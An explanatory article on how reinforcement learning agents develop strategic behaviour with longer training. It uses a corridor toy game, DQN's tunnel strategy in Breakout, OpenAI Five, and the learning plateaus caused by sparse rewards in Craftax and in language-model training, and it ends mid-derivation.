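# How Strategic Behaviour Emerges as Reinforcement Learning Agents Train for Longer

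## Reinforcement learning, training time and what counts as strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right move. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Atari games, Go and multiplayer video games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve language models. Many of these programs behave differently late in training than they did early on. At first they react to their immediate situation, but later they use tactics that sacrifice something now for a gain many moves later. The best-known case is an Atari program that learned to tunnel around the wall of bricks in Breakout. A toy game can explain the terms researchers use for such changes.

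### A corridor, a coin and a chest

In an example game, a character starts on the leftmost square of a 51-square corridor. Stepping left once collects a coin worth +1, and stepping right 51 times opens a chest worth +10. Either reward ends the game, and no other move earns anything.

The agent is the program that picks the moves, and the environment is the corridor with its contents. The state is the situation at a given moment, which in this game is the square the character stands on. (In many games the agent sees only part of the state, which researchers call an observation.) An action is a move left or right, a reward is the number the agent receives after an action, and an episode is one play from the first move to the coin or the chest. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the probability of each action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network,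 and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Before training, the agent moves left or right more or less at random. Its choices have to stay partly random for a while, because an agent that found the coin on its first move and always repeated that move would never open the chest. Trying actions whose value is still uncertain is called exploration, and every training method has to balance it against repeating actions that have already earned a reward.

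What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Kevin Murphy gives the standard formula in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

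The coin gives a reward of +1 immediately. The chest gives +10, but 50 steps later, so at the start it is worth 10 × γ⁵⁰. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 0.05, roughly a twentieth of the coin's value. With 0.99, it is about 6.05, so the chest is the better choice. The break-even point is near 0.955. The best behaviour therefore depends on the discount factor, even though the corridor is the same. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that always takes the coin has learned the best behaviour, and further training, however long, should not send it to the chest.

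The discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead an agent looks. Murphy treats 1 − γ as the chance that the game ends at the next step, so the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At zero the agent is "completely myopic" and maximises only the next reward. Large systems have used values very close to 1. OpenAI (2018) trained OpenAI Five, a team of five cooperating networks, to play the team video game Dota 2, and raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run. This lengthened the time it takes a future reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds of play to five minutes. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), a study of the same system, gives a value of 1 − 1/6300, which by the same formula is a horizon of 6,300 steps, or about 14 minutes of play.

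The last basic term is the value function, the agent's estimate of the return it will get from a given state. That return depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.99, the chest is worth six coins to an agent that walks straight to it. An agent that still moves at random reaches the chest from the first square in one episode out of 52, usually after much wandering. For that agent, a first step to the left returns 1, while a first step to the right returns about 0.76 on average, nearly all of it from drifting back to the coin. The chest contributes less than 0.004. Early training therefore pushes the policy towards the coin, even though the best policy goes the other way. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the return of the agent's current policy. Once the agent always takes the coin, its regret is about 5.05 (6.05 minus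 1), and it stays there until the agent reaches the chest often enough through exploration to change its estimates.

### What "longer" is measured in

Researchers count training time in at least six units.

| Unit | What it counts | Why the number does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | One picture that the game draws | Some papers count every frame, others only the frames on which the agent acts |
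| Step | One action and its result | An action covers more game time in some set-ups than in others |
| Episode | One play from start to finish | Length varies with the game and with the agent's skill |
| Update | One change to the network's weights | An update may draw on a few dozen steps or on millions |
| Epoch | One pass through a fixed set of data, or a block of updates of whatever size the researchers choose | It has no standard size in reinforcement learning |
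| Hour | Clock time | It depends on the hardware and on how many copies of the game run at once |

Frames are the most confusing measure of training time. Atari agents usually choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between. *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on Atari games in which rewards are hard to find, therefore separates "game frames" from "training frames" and warns that it can be hard to tell which one a reported number refers to. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a critique of how researchers evaluate Atari agents, puts the customary training run at 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. A paper that counts only the frames on which the agent chooses an action will report the same run as 50 million frames.

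Measuring training in episodes is misleading in a different way, because better players survive longer in many Atari games. If two agents have each played 10,000 episodes, the quicker learner has had more practice, which exaggerates its lead. Episode lengths also differ in the corridor, where a thousand episodes take 1,000 steps for an agent that always takes the coin and 51,000 for one that always walks to the chest. The definition of an episode also varies, since some researchers end it when the player loses a life and others when the game is over.

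Updates and hours can vary even more in how much training they represent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes settings for OpenAI Five in which a single update used up to 2,949,120 steps. Seventeen updates of that size use as many steps as the whole customary Atari run. The 2018 version of the system played 180 years' worth of Dota every day, on 128,000 processor cores. The final system trained for ten months (180 days excluding restarts and reversals), but no one else can tell from that figure how long they would need. Anyone comparing two papers has to convert both to agent steps first, and even then an agent may learn far more from a step in one game than from a step in another.

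A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one point in training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see how the agent played at each stage. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the exploratory moves. Researchers can compare runs that differ only in their seed to see how much of a result is due to chance. A learning curve plots performance against training time. In the corridor example, the curve might stay at 1 for a long time, which researchers call a plateau, and then climb to 10.

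Learning curves require careful interpretation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* plots individual runs alongside their average for the Atari game Centipede, where one algorithm reaches a high score early and then loses it. Reporting only the best checkpoint would hide this drop. Averaging over seeds can hide abrupt improvements, because the average rises smoothly if each run improves at a different time. Learning curves also show only the score, so readers can only guess at the behaviour that produced it.

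### Telling strategic behaviour from reactive behaviour

Behaviour is reactive if the immediate situation and the immediate reward are enough to explain it. It is strategic if the agent chooses actions for the state they lead to many steps later, whatever they earn at once. An observer sees only the actions, but can compare them with those of a myopic agent, which has a discount factor of zero. If the myopic agent would make the same moves in the same position, those moves are not evidence of strategy. The trained agent's behaviour counts as strategic if, in episode after episode, it passes up a reward the myopic agent would take and reaches a state from which it collects more than it gave up. In the corridor, the agent that walks past the coin to the chest meets this test. To check that it isn't simply walking right regardless of the chest, the observer can empty the chest and train a new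 agent. If the new agent also walks right, the chest was not the reason.

OpenAI Five showed both kinds of behaviour. For part of its development, the network's input did not include shrapnel zones, areas where projectiles rain down. The agents learned to walk out of a zone once their health began to drop, but not to avoid entering it, which is highly reactive behaviour. The same agents gave up immediate gold to group together and attack the enemy's towers, which gained them control of the map later in the game. OpenAI took this as a sign that the system was optimising over a long horizon. The behaviour passes the test above, though the evidence comes from the team's observation of matches, not a controlled experiment.

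The definition covers behaviour and doesn't specify how the network produces it. A policy of going right on every square is strategic in this sense if training selected it because it led to the chest at the end, even if nothing in the network represents a chest. Behaviour alone seldom shows whether an agent also works out the consequences of its moves in advance.

### What "emergence" means

Here, a behaviour is emergent when training produces a qualitative change that the reward did not specify. In Dota 2, skilled players practise "creep blocking", which means walking in front of their own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down, so that the fighting starts closer to their own side of the map. OpenAI taught its one-against-one agent to creep block by rewarding it specifically for doing so. Later, a member of the team left a two-against-two model training over a holiday to see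 how much the extra time would improve it, and it learned to creep block "without any special guidance or reward". Only the second model's creep blocking counts as emergent. This is a single anecdote, and nobody was watching when the behaviour appeared.

By this standard, some skills that look emergent are not. OpenAI reported that its heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games. After several hours of training they were "farming" (killing weak units for gold), and after several days they were stealing resources from opponents and moving around the map to help one another. Coordinated attacks by all five heroes came later still. These attacks are a better candidate for emergence than farming, which was close to what the designers had asked for because the agents were already rewarded for gaining wealth and landing the killing blow on a unit.

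"Emergent" here covers both gradual and sudden changes. OpenAI's account gives the order in which the behaviours appeared and roughly when, which fits either kind of change equally well. Writers on language models often use "emergent" for abilities that appear all at once, though how many of those jumps are real is disputed.

### Longer training, larger networks and search

An agent can also improve for reasons other than longer training, such as a larger network or more computation before each move. Any claim about the effect of training time needs to separate these causes, but large projects tend to change several things at once. Berner and colleagues used a network 20 times as large as that of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, trained it for 25 times as long and used 50 to 150 times as much data in each update.

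Even within OpenAI Five's own history, other things changed along with training time. More than twenty times, the team used a procedure it called "surgery" to transfer the trained network into a new version with different inputs, a different size or updated game rules, and then continued training. The team also changed the discount factor, which directly affects strategy. An agent that becomes more far-sighted after its discount factor rises from 0.998 to 0.9997 may simply be pursuing a new objective, as the corridor agent would if someone raised its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 halfway through training. The cleanest evidence about training time comes from checkpoints of a single run in which the network, game, reward and discount factor all stay fixed.

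Computation at the moment of decision is mostly search, which means trying out sequences of moves in a simulation and picking the one that turns out best. Search needs a model, which predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, distinguishes model-free methods, which learn a policy without learning a model, from model-based methods, which learn a model and derive the policy from it. Some model-based systems use the model only during training, so not all of them search when they play. Given a map of the corridor, a search program could find the chest in its first episode without any training. A model-free agent has to reach the chest by chance, probably many times, before its policy changes.

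AlphaGo combined a trained network with search, so it looked ahead by design and could search deeper without further training. OpenAI Five was model-free and used no search, so any foresight in its play had to come from training.

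## How an agent playing Breakout learned to tunnel behind the wall

In Breakout, an Atari game from the 1970s, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. A player who misses the ball loses one of five lives. In 2015 the London AI company DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned the game from the screen and the score alone. Early in training it missed the ball most of the time. It then learned to return nearly every ball, and later it began to dig a channel through the bricks at the side. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, call this the optimal strategy for the game. DQN is model-free and does no search while it plays, so it must have learned to tunnel during training.

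### Why the tunnel pays

The wall of bricks does not reach the top of the screen. In ordinary play, the ball hits a brick and comes back down, so the player clears roughly one brick per return and risks missing the ball each time.

Once a gap runs all the way through the wall, a ball sent into it bounces between the ceiling and the top row, breaking bricks. *The Breakout Game*, a programming exercise from Willamette University, points out that the player doesn't have to worry about the paddle while this lasts. With a tunnel, the player therefore breaks more bricks per return and has fewer chances to miss.

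DeepMind's researchers had not thought of tunnelling, according to Jacobson (2015) in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said the same in a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), and joked that the developers were not very good at Breakout. The game's players already knew the tactic, but DQN rediscovered it without ever seeing anyone play. The game is named after "breaking out", and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the tunnel as a strategy that people also use.

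### How DQN learns

DQN's input is the four most recent frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and reduced to brightness values. The frames pass through three convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns anywhere on the screen, and then two more layers that combine those patterns. The network outputs one number for each of Breakout's four actions: moving left, moving right, doing nothing, and "fire", which launches a new ball.

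Each output is the Q-value of one action, an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The value of a state is the highest of its Q-values. DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action otherwise. All its moves are random at the start of training, and the random share falls to one in ten over the first million decisions.

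To improve its estimates, DQN compares each one with a target that it calculates one decision later:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and θ⁻ denotes the weights of an older copy of the network. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Training adjusts the current weights to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the target y. Suppose the network gave an action a Q-value of 5, the ball then broke a brick for a reward of 1, and the best Q-value in the next state is 6. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so training raises the estimate. If the episode ends there, the target is just r.

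A neural network that learns from its own estimates can easily become unstable, and Mnih and colleagues used two techniques to prevent this. The first is a replay memory, which holds the last million decisions, or about 18 hours of play. DQN trains on batches of 32 decisions drawn from it at random. Without it, an agent that currently favours moving left would train mostly on scenes from the left of the screen, which could lock in a bad habit. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance fell severely when the team switched the replay memory off. The second technique is to use the older copy of the network, called the target network, to set the targets. The program updates this copy only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between updates while the current network learns to match them.

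In the real game, a brick's points depend on its colour, and the top rows are worth the most, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation of the Atari software. But Mnih and colleagues capped every positive reward at 1 during training, so DQN had no reason to prefer the top rows for their points. They also ended the training episode whenever the agent lost a life. Missing the ball carried no separate penalty, but it stopped the agent from earning rewards for any more bricks in that episode. The tunnel was worth learning because it let the agent break bricks faster and kept the episode going.

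The team trained a separate network on each of 49 games with the same settings, for the usual 38 days of play each, or 50 million of the frames on which DQN acts. The team chose those settings using five of the games, including Breakout, so Breakout is a less independent test of the method than most of the other 44, although none of the settings refers to tunnels.

### How the payoff spreads backwards

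The ball first gets behind the wall by luck. An agent that knocks out bricks here and there will eventually open a gap, and a ball will go through it. The agent then collects a burst of rewards, and the replay memory stores the decisions that led to them.

Training first raises the Q-values of the decisions made during the burst, because rewards follow them directly. The decision just before the ball came out above the wall brought no reward (r = 0), but the state after it now has a high value. The target is 0.99 times that value, so the estimate for this decision rises too. Later updates do the same for the decision before it, and so on back to the shot that sent the ball into the gap, then to the earlier shots that cleared the channel. Each update compares only two neighbouring states, but a long series of them carries value back to decisions made many seconds earlier, without the network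 ever looking ahead through the game.

A reward can take a long time to affect the estimates for much earlier decisions. If the agent kept a separate estimate for every possible screen, a reward could move back by only one decision each time the program refreshed the target network, because all the targets between refreshes come from the same old copy of the network. A reward 100 decisions away would need 100 refreshes. A neural network can spread the reward back faster because it uses the same weights for similar screens. When training raises the estimated value of one screen with a nearly finished channel, it also tends to raise the value of others that look like it.

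Discounting also reduces how much the payoff adds to the value of earlier actions. In the example below, the ball breaks ten extra bricks if it gets behind the wall. The timings are invented, but the discount factor is the one DQN used.

| Situation | Decisions until the ball is behind the wall | Seconds of play | Weight left | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is behind the wall | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
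| Ball is about to enter the gap | 10 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| Ball leaves the paddle towards the gap | 30 | 2 | 0.74 | 7.4 |
| Last brick in the channel breaks | 60 | 4 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| First shot at the side column | 200 | 13.3 | 0.13 | 1.3 |

The first shot at the side gains only 1.3, but that can be enough to make the agent choose it, because a brick in the side column earns +1 like any other and the agent loses little or nothing by starting there. This makes Breakout much easier than the corridor with the coin and the chest, since digging the tunnel is more like walking down a corridor with coins all along the way.

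The tunnel is a weaker example of strategy than its fame suggests, because DQN gives up hardly any reward that a myopic agent would take. It is still strategic because the agent keeps aiming at one column when other bricks would give the same reward, and it prefers that column because a finished tunnel lets the ball get behind the wall.

Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's value estimates during a game, and the curve fits this account. The value is about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks, climbs to about 21 when the ball is about to break through, and passes 23 once it has. Each brick counts as 1, so these values are discounted counts of the bricks to come. The rise to 21 comes before the burst of rewards, as expected if the payoff has spread backwards. The size of the rise from 21 to 23 is also about right. A state nine decisions (0.6 seconds) before one worth 23 would be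 worth 23 × 0.99⁹, or about 21, if the agent earned nothing in between.

That is a single curve, which the team picked as an illustration. But Zahavy and colleagues (2016), in *Graying the Black Box*, found the same pattern when they sorted a DQN agent's Breakout states into clusters. The value rose gradually as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel and peaked when it was open. Once the agent entered the clusters where it dug the tunnel, it stayed in them until it finished digging.

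### How far ahead the agent looks

DQN's discount factor of 0.99 gives it a horizon of about 100 decisions. That is about 6.7 seconds of play, because DQN makes one decision every four frames and the game runs at 60 frames a second. A reward 69 decisions, or 4.6 seconds, away has half the weight of an immediate one. The reward for a brick that will break in 20 seconds has about 5% of the weight of the reward for one that breaks now.

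Kumaran and Hassabis called the tunnel strategy "surprisingly far-sighted". It is far-sighted for Breakout, where the ball crosses the screen in moments, but its horizon of a few seconds is short compared with OpenAI Five's.

Ordinary play knocks out some side bricks by accident, and a half-open channel is much closer to the reward for getting the ball behind the wall. DQN can therefore learn to finish channels before it learns to start them, without having to foresee the whole tunnel from the first brick.

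### When the tunnel came into focus

Mnih and colleagues described the tunnel but did not measure when it appeared during training. Lapuschkin and colleagues did, using a public reimplementation of DQN. They trained six networks on Breakout for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They then let a fully trained network play for 2,000 frames and took 500 frames from early in the game and 500 from late in it. They gave every checkpoint these same frames as input, because the early checkpoints would seldom have reached a screen with a tunnel by playing their own games.

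For each frame, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate every pixel's relevance, meaning how much it contributed to the network's output. The method starts from the network's highest Q-value, divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The researchers then added up the relevance in three regions: a box around the ball, a box around the paddle, and the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall, which they counted as the tunnel.

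Large objects collect more relevance simply by covering more pixels, and better-trained networks predict higher returns, which inflates relevance everywhere. To correct for both, the researchers used a relative measure:

r = (relevance on object ÷ total relevance in frame) × (area of frame ÷ area of object)

If the paddle covers 1% of the frame and receives 5% of the relevance, its relative relevance r is 5 (this r is unrelated to the reward). An object with a value of 1 is as relevant per pixel as the frame is on average.

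The ball gained relevance first, before the networks could play even passably, and the paddle followed a few epochs later. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this order to timing, because the ball's position and direction immediately predict a change in score, while moving the paddle affects the score only later, by keeping the ball in play. The tunnel gained relevance last. The researchers report that the networks first tried to dig at roughly epoch 40 and that relevance shifted to the tunnel at about epoch 50, kept rising until around epoch 80 and then stayed almost constant. The shift therefore took 30 to 40 epochs, or three to four million updates, which is short compared with the 120 epochs of little change that followed.

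Poor paddle control may help explain why the tunnel came so late. The researchers also trained a smaller network with one fully connected layer instead of two. It began responding to the ball and the paddle very early, but it returned only about three balls in four, and the tunnel never became important to it. If digging a tunnel takes five more returns, an agent with that success rate has a 24% chance of making them all (0.75⁵). At 98% per return, the chance is 90%. An agent that will probably miss the ball before finishing a tunnel gains little from starting one, even if it aims at the right place.

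The network's depth and the size of its replay memory also affected when the agent's focus shifted. A network with one fewer convolutional layer took about five epochs longer to focus on the ball and paddle, and its shift to the tunnel came in two stages. With a replay memory of 50,000 decisions instead of a million, the shift started earlier, was more gradual and ended with less relevance on the tunnel. With five million, it came later and more abruptly. The researchers attribute this to a large memory staying full of short, clumsy games from early training for a long time. The game and the reward were the same in all these runs, so how sudden a new strategy looks can depend on the size of the replay memory.

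There are two reasons to be careful with the dates. First, Lapuschkin and colleagues observe that the Q-values of the four actions usually differ only slightly, so most of the value that their method divides among the pixels is common to all four. High relevance on the tunnel means that the tunnel raises the predicted return, but the tunnel doesn't necessarily determine whether the paddle goes left or right. Second, the result depends on the method. When the researchers applied sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each pixel, it did not highlight the tunnel at any stage. They consider sensitivity analysis less informative, and their observations of play support the later date for the tunnel. Still, the order of ball, paddle and tunnel is more certain than any particular epoch number.

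### The agent that could not restart

The fully trained agent sometimes failed to launch a new ball after losing one late in the game, when most of the bricks were gone. With the agent's random moves switched off, Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded one such case at step 764. The agent moved right to catch the ball, missed, and ended up with its paddle half hidden at the edge of the screen. The network chose "right" again, but the paddle could go no further. The picture therefore stayed the same, so the network kept choosing "right" indefinitely. Pressing "fire" would have ended the deadlock. In normal play, one move in ten is random, so the agent eventually presses "fire" by chance, which hides the problem.

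The agent had learned to press "fire" early in training, when it constantly lost balls. The replay memory had long since discarded those early games, and well-trained agents rarely lose a ball in front of a nearly empty wall, so the network had few examples of that situation to learn from.

The researchers suggest two interpretations of the agent's intelligence. One is that tunnelling is an advanced strategic task that requires the agent to plan many steps ahead to create a favourable position. The other is that the only intelligence is in the design of the training process, since reinforcement learning is built to reward delayed gratification. They think the failure to restart supports the second interpretation, because the agent did not carry over a simple piece of knowledge from one stage of the game to another.

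The second reading fits better with how DQN works, because value spreading backward is enough to produce the tunnel without any planning during play. The agent's failure to press "fire" also supports this reading, since an agent that had learned what "fire" does and worked out the consequences of its moves would have pressed it. But this evidence is indirect, because it concerns a rare screen and not the tunnel itself. Experiments that alter the wall or move the tunnel are a more direct test.

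DeepMind called the tunnel "a relatively long-term strategy" in its 2015 paper. But in a University of Oxford lecture a year later, Hassabis described the Atari agent as a "stimulus response system" without much long-term planning, in contrast to AlphaGo. Both descriptions can be right, because DQN responds to the current screen in ways that training has shaped to lead to points several seconds later.

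### The "600 episodes" and "240 minutes" figures

Popular accounts often say that DQN found the tunnel after 600 episodes or 240 minutes of training. The first figure comes from DeepMind's caption to a video published with the 2015 paper, which describes play after 100, 200, 400 and 600 episodes and says the agent had found the tunnel by the last of these. Walsh (2015), in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*, repeated the caption almost word for word the day after the paper came out. Hassabis gave slightly different numbers at Oxford, where he said the agent played poorly after 100 games, reached human level after 300, and found the tunnel after another 200, for a total of 500.

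Neither count fits easily with the published training schedule. For the random share of moves to fall to one in ten within 600 games, the average game would have to last almost 1,700 decisions, or nearly two minutes. An agent that misses most balls loses its five lives much faster. The mismatch is larger with the results of Lapuschkin and colleagues, whose networks began to dig after about four million updates. Even with an update at every decision, 600 games would have to average more than seven minutes each to provide that many. DeepMind may have used different settings for the demonstration, or counted something other than full games. Either way, the figure of 600 is a poor guide to how much experience an agent needs to learn to tunnel.

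The "240 minutes" figure has no traceable DeepMind source. It may come from a video that the researcher Károly Zsolnai-Fehér made with DeepMind's released code and posted in March 2015 as *Fun with DeepMind's Deep Q-learning*, although neither the post nor the video's description mentions 240 minutes. Let's Play Index's *Google DeepMind's Deep Q-learning playing Atari Breakout!* lists more than 1.3 million views for the video. A full DQN run took 12 to 14 days on one graphics processor, so 240 minutes would be little more than 1% of it.

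### A game DQN could not learn

In the paper that introduced the tunnel, Mnih and colleagues wrote that games demanding longer-term planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge, were still a major challenge for every existing agent. The player in that game has to climb ladders, jump over gaps and avoid a skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. At the news conference that Jacobson covered, Mnih said DQN failed at some games because it starts by pressing keys at random and works out what led to high scores, which doesn't always work. Random play breaks bricks in Breakout within the first few minutes, but it almost never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge, so there is no reward whose value could spread back to earlier moves. Later agents with better exploration made progress on the game, and Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without any game-specific knowledge.

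## Why learning stalls and then jumps when rewards are rare

Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case of a problem that slows learning in many games. An agent can only reinforce behaviour it sometimes produces. While successes are rare, it has little to learn from, so it improves slowly and successes stay rare. Once they become common, each improvement brings more successes to learn from, and the score can climb in much less time than the plateau lasted.

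### How fast an agent learns a single decision

Unlike DQN, policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. After an episode, they make the actions the agent took more probable, in proportion to the return. The simplest is REINFORCE, whose learning speed in a game with only one decision can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The policy has one adjustable number, the logit θ, which sets the probability of success p:

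p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

As θ rises, p climbs from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve. The expected return is simply p. On average, REINFORCE moves θ at a speed proportional to the slope of the expected return, which for this curve is p(1 − p):

dθ/dt = r p(1 − p)

Here r is the rate of training, not a reward. The same slope converts a change in θ into a change in p, so the factor appears twice:

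dp/dt = r p²(1 − p)²

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) bases its theory of plateaus on this calculation. One factor of p comes from the data, because only a share p of the attempts succeeds, and a failed attempt earns no reward and so leaves θ unchanged. The other comes from the curve, which is so flat near the bottom that a change in θ barely moves p. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right action every time, so the factor from the data disappears and the speed is r p(1 − p)².

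The table gives the time each method needs for each stretch of the climb from 1% to 50%, in units of 1/r.

| Success probability | Time with REINFORCE | Time with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 31.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.14 |

Starting from a success probability of 0.01, REINFORCE takes about 108 units in total and spends 95 of them, or 88%, below a probability of 0.1. With a teacher, the agent needs less than 6 units in total. If the agent starts at 0.001, REINFORCE needs about 1,013 units, so the plateau is roughly ten times longer when success is ten times rarer.

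The slowdown also occurs in policies with more than one logit. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves that if no policy has more than a small chance ε of receiving a positive reward, the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as ε does, provided that the probabilities respond smoothly to the weights. The paper uses this result to argue for rewarding exploration itself.

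### Several right choices in a row

Most tactics need more than one correct decision. Suppose the agent has to make H choices, gets each one right with probability q, and earns a reward only if all of them are right. The chance of success is then q^H. If each choice has its own logit, the slope of the expected return with respect to one of them is q^H(1 − q), and each choice improves at the speed

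dq/dt = r q^(H+1) (1 − q)²

When H = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. With q = 0.1, a chain of five choices improves 10,000 times more slowly than a single choice, because the agent rarely gets the other four right in the same episode, so it rarely learns that the fifth was right.

Because the agent must get every choice right to earn the reward, its success rate also rises steeply once each choice becomes fairly reliable. With ten choices, an agent that gets each one right half the time succeeds in about one episode in 1,000. At 80% per choice it succeeds in about one in nine, and at 95% in about six in ten. Part of any such jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nine right choices out of ten.

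### Batches without a single success

These formulas describe average progress. In practice, an agent learns from a limited batch of episodes at a time, and a batch may contain no successes. If p is 0.001, a batch of 256 episodes has a 77% chance of containing none (0.999²⁵⁶). When that happens, REINFORCE doesn't change the policy.

Luck therefore has a large effect on when a plateau ends. At p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 episodes on average, but in one run in 20 it takes more than 3,000. Two runs of the same agent with different random seeds can leave the plateau at quite different times even when they are able to learn the same things.

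Language models are often trained by having them make several attempts at the same problem and reinforcing the better ones. This fails in the same way when every attempt scores zero. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes a new method of this kind, found that early in training most groups of 32 attempts at a problem gave no signal because every attempt failed. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) gave extra weight to problems that the model seldom solves. On an arithmetic task, this raised the score from 0.025 to about 0.8, compared with 0.74 under the usual weightings. But all the methods reached 0.74 at about the same pace, so the extra weight helped with the hard problems left at the end and did little to shorten the slow start.

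### Craftax and reachability

Craftax is a survival and dungeon game with 67 achievements. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each one in an episode. Early achievements include making a wooden pickaxe, and the last is beating a boss at the bottom of the dungeon. Gathering materials for armour exposes the character to monsters, but the armour makes the dungeon easier to survive, so good play has to be strategic in the sense used here.

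In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) measured how often an untrained agent completes the game's achievements by accident. In 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, a randomly initialised network placed a stone in 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. It never completed 53 of the 67 achievements. Cornelisse also trained a network from scratch for 20 billion steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. This network had no human games to copy, yet it reached 71% of the maximum return. It crafted armour, cast fireballs and fought its way down to the sixth level of the dungeon.

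Some of the 53 achievements may be reachable by luck in a long training run. An achievement that never occurs in 1,000 episodes could still have a probability of up to about 0.3% per episode. Twenty billion steps contain two million episodes of 10,000 steps, so even an event that happens by chance in one episode in 100,000 would occur about 20 times. Luck can't account for the deepest levels, which require a long series of earlier steps to go right.

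Cornelisse explains the progress with the idea of reachability, borrowed from research on how agents cope with unfamiliar situations. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. That definition is too broad to explain a plateau, because a random agent has a tiny chance of doing almost anything the game allows. Cornelisse uses the word less formally, for the achievements that the agent's current policy is likely to come across, and this set grows as the agent learns.

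For example, the character needs a pickaxe to mine stone before it can place any. Cornelisse measured that a random agent places a stone in 1% of episodes. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes a pickaxe in 10% of episodes and places a stone in 10% of those. Once the agent has learned to make a pickaxe every time, it places a stone in 10% of episodes without having learned anything about stone. It then has ten times as many successes from which to learn to place stones, and learning that will make success at the next skill more frequent in the same way.

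A reward for each achievement is essential to this process. If Craftax rewarded the agent only for beating the final boss, the agent would face a very long chain of choices with nothing to reinforce along the way. The amount of training probably mattered as well. According to the Craftax project's page, earlier methods with a budget of one billion steps completed no achievements from the two hardest of the game's four classes. Cornelisse used 20 times as many steps, but the agents also differed, so comparing the two projects can't show how much of the gain came from the extra training.

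### How easy tasks prepare the way for hard ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives this stepping-stone effect a precise form in a theorem. The theorem concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's final answer and gives no credit for the working. Huang, Wen and colleagues use the term "implicit curriculum" to explain how such a model can learn long problems when it almost never gets one right. In a mixture of easy and hard problems, the model learns the easy ones first, and this makes the harder ones learnable, although nobody has arranged them in order.

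In the theorem's task, the model receives a starting state and a list of L operations, and has to report the state after applying them in order. Each operation is simple, but their order affects the result, as with turns of a cube. The model is a very small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It can already carry out any single operation, and that part stays fixed. Training changes only the attention layer, which picks the operation to apply at each step. At the start, this layer spreads its attention evenly over the whole list. The training problems come in several lengths, each R times as long as the one before, and every length is equally common. There are d possible states, and the results describe how training time grows when d is very large.

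Short lists are learnable on their own, up to a length C that depends on how cleanly the fixed part separates right answers from wrong ones. At more than twice that length, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with L, and a model trained on long lists alone is stuck at guessing. In a mixture that starts at length C, Huang and colleagues measure the plateau from the moment the model solves 99% of problems at one length to the moment it solves 1% at the next. If R is large (in the theorem, it grows with d), then apart from logarithmic factors

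plateau length ≈ (L_max / η) × d^(C − 1)

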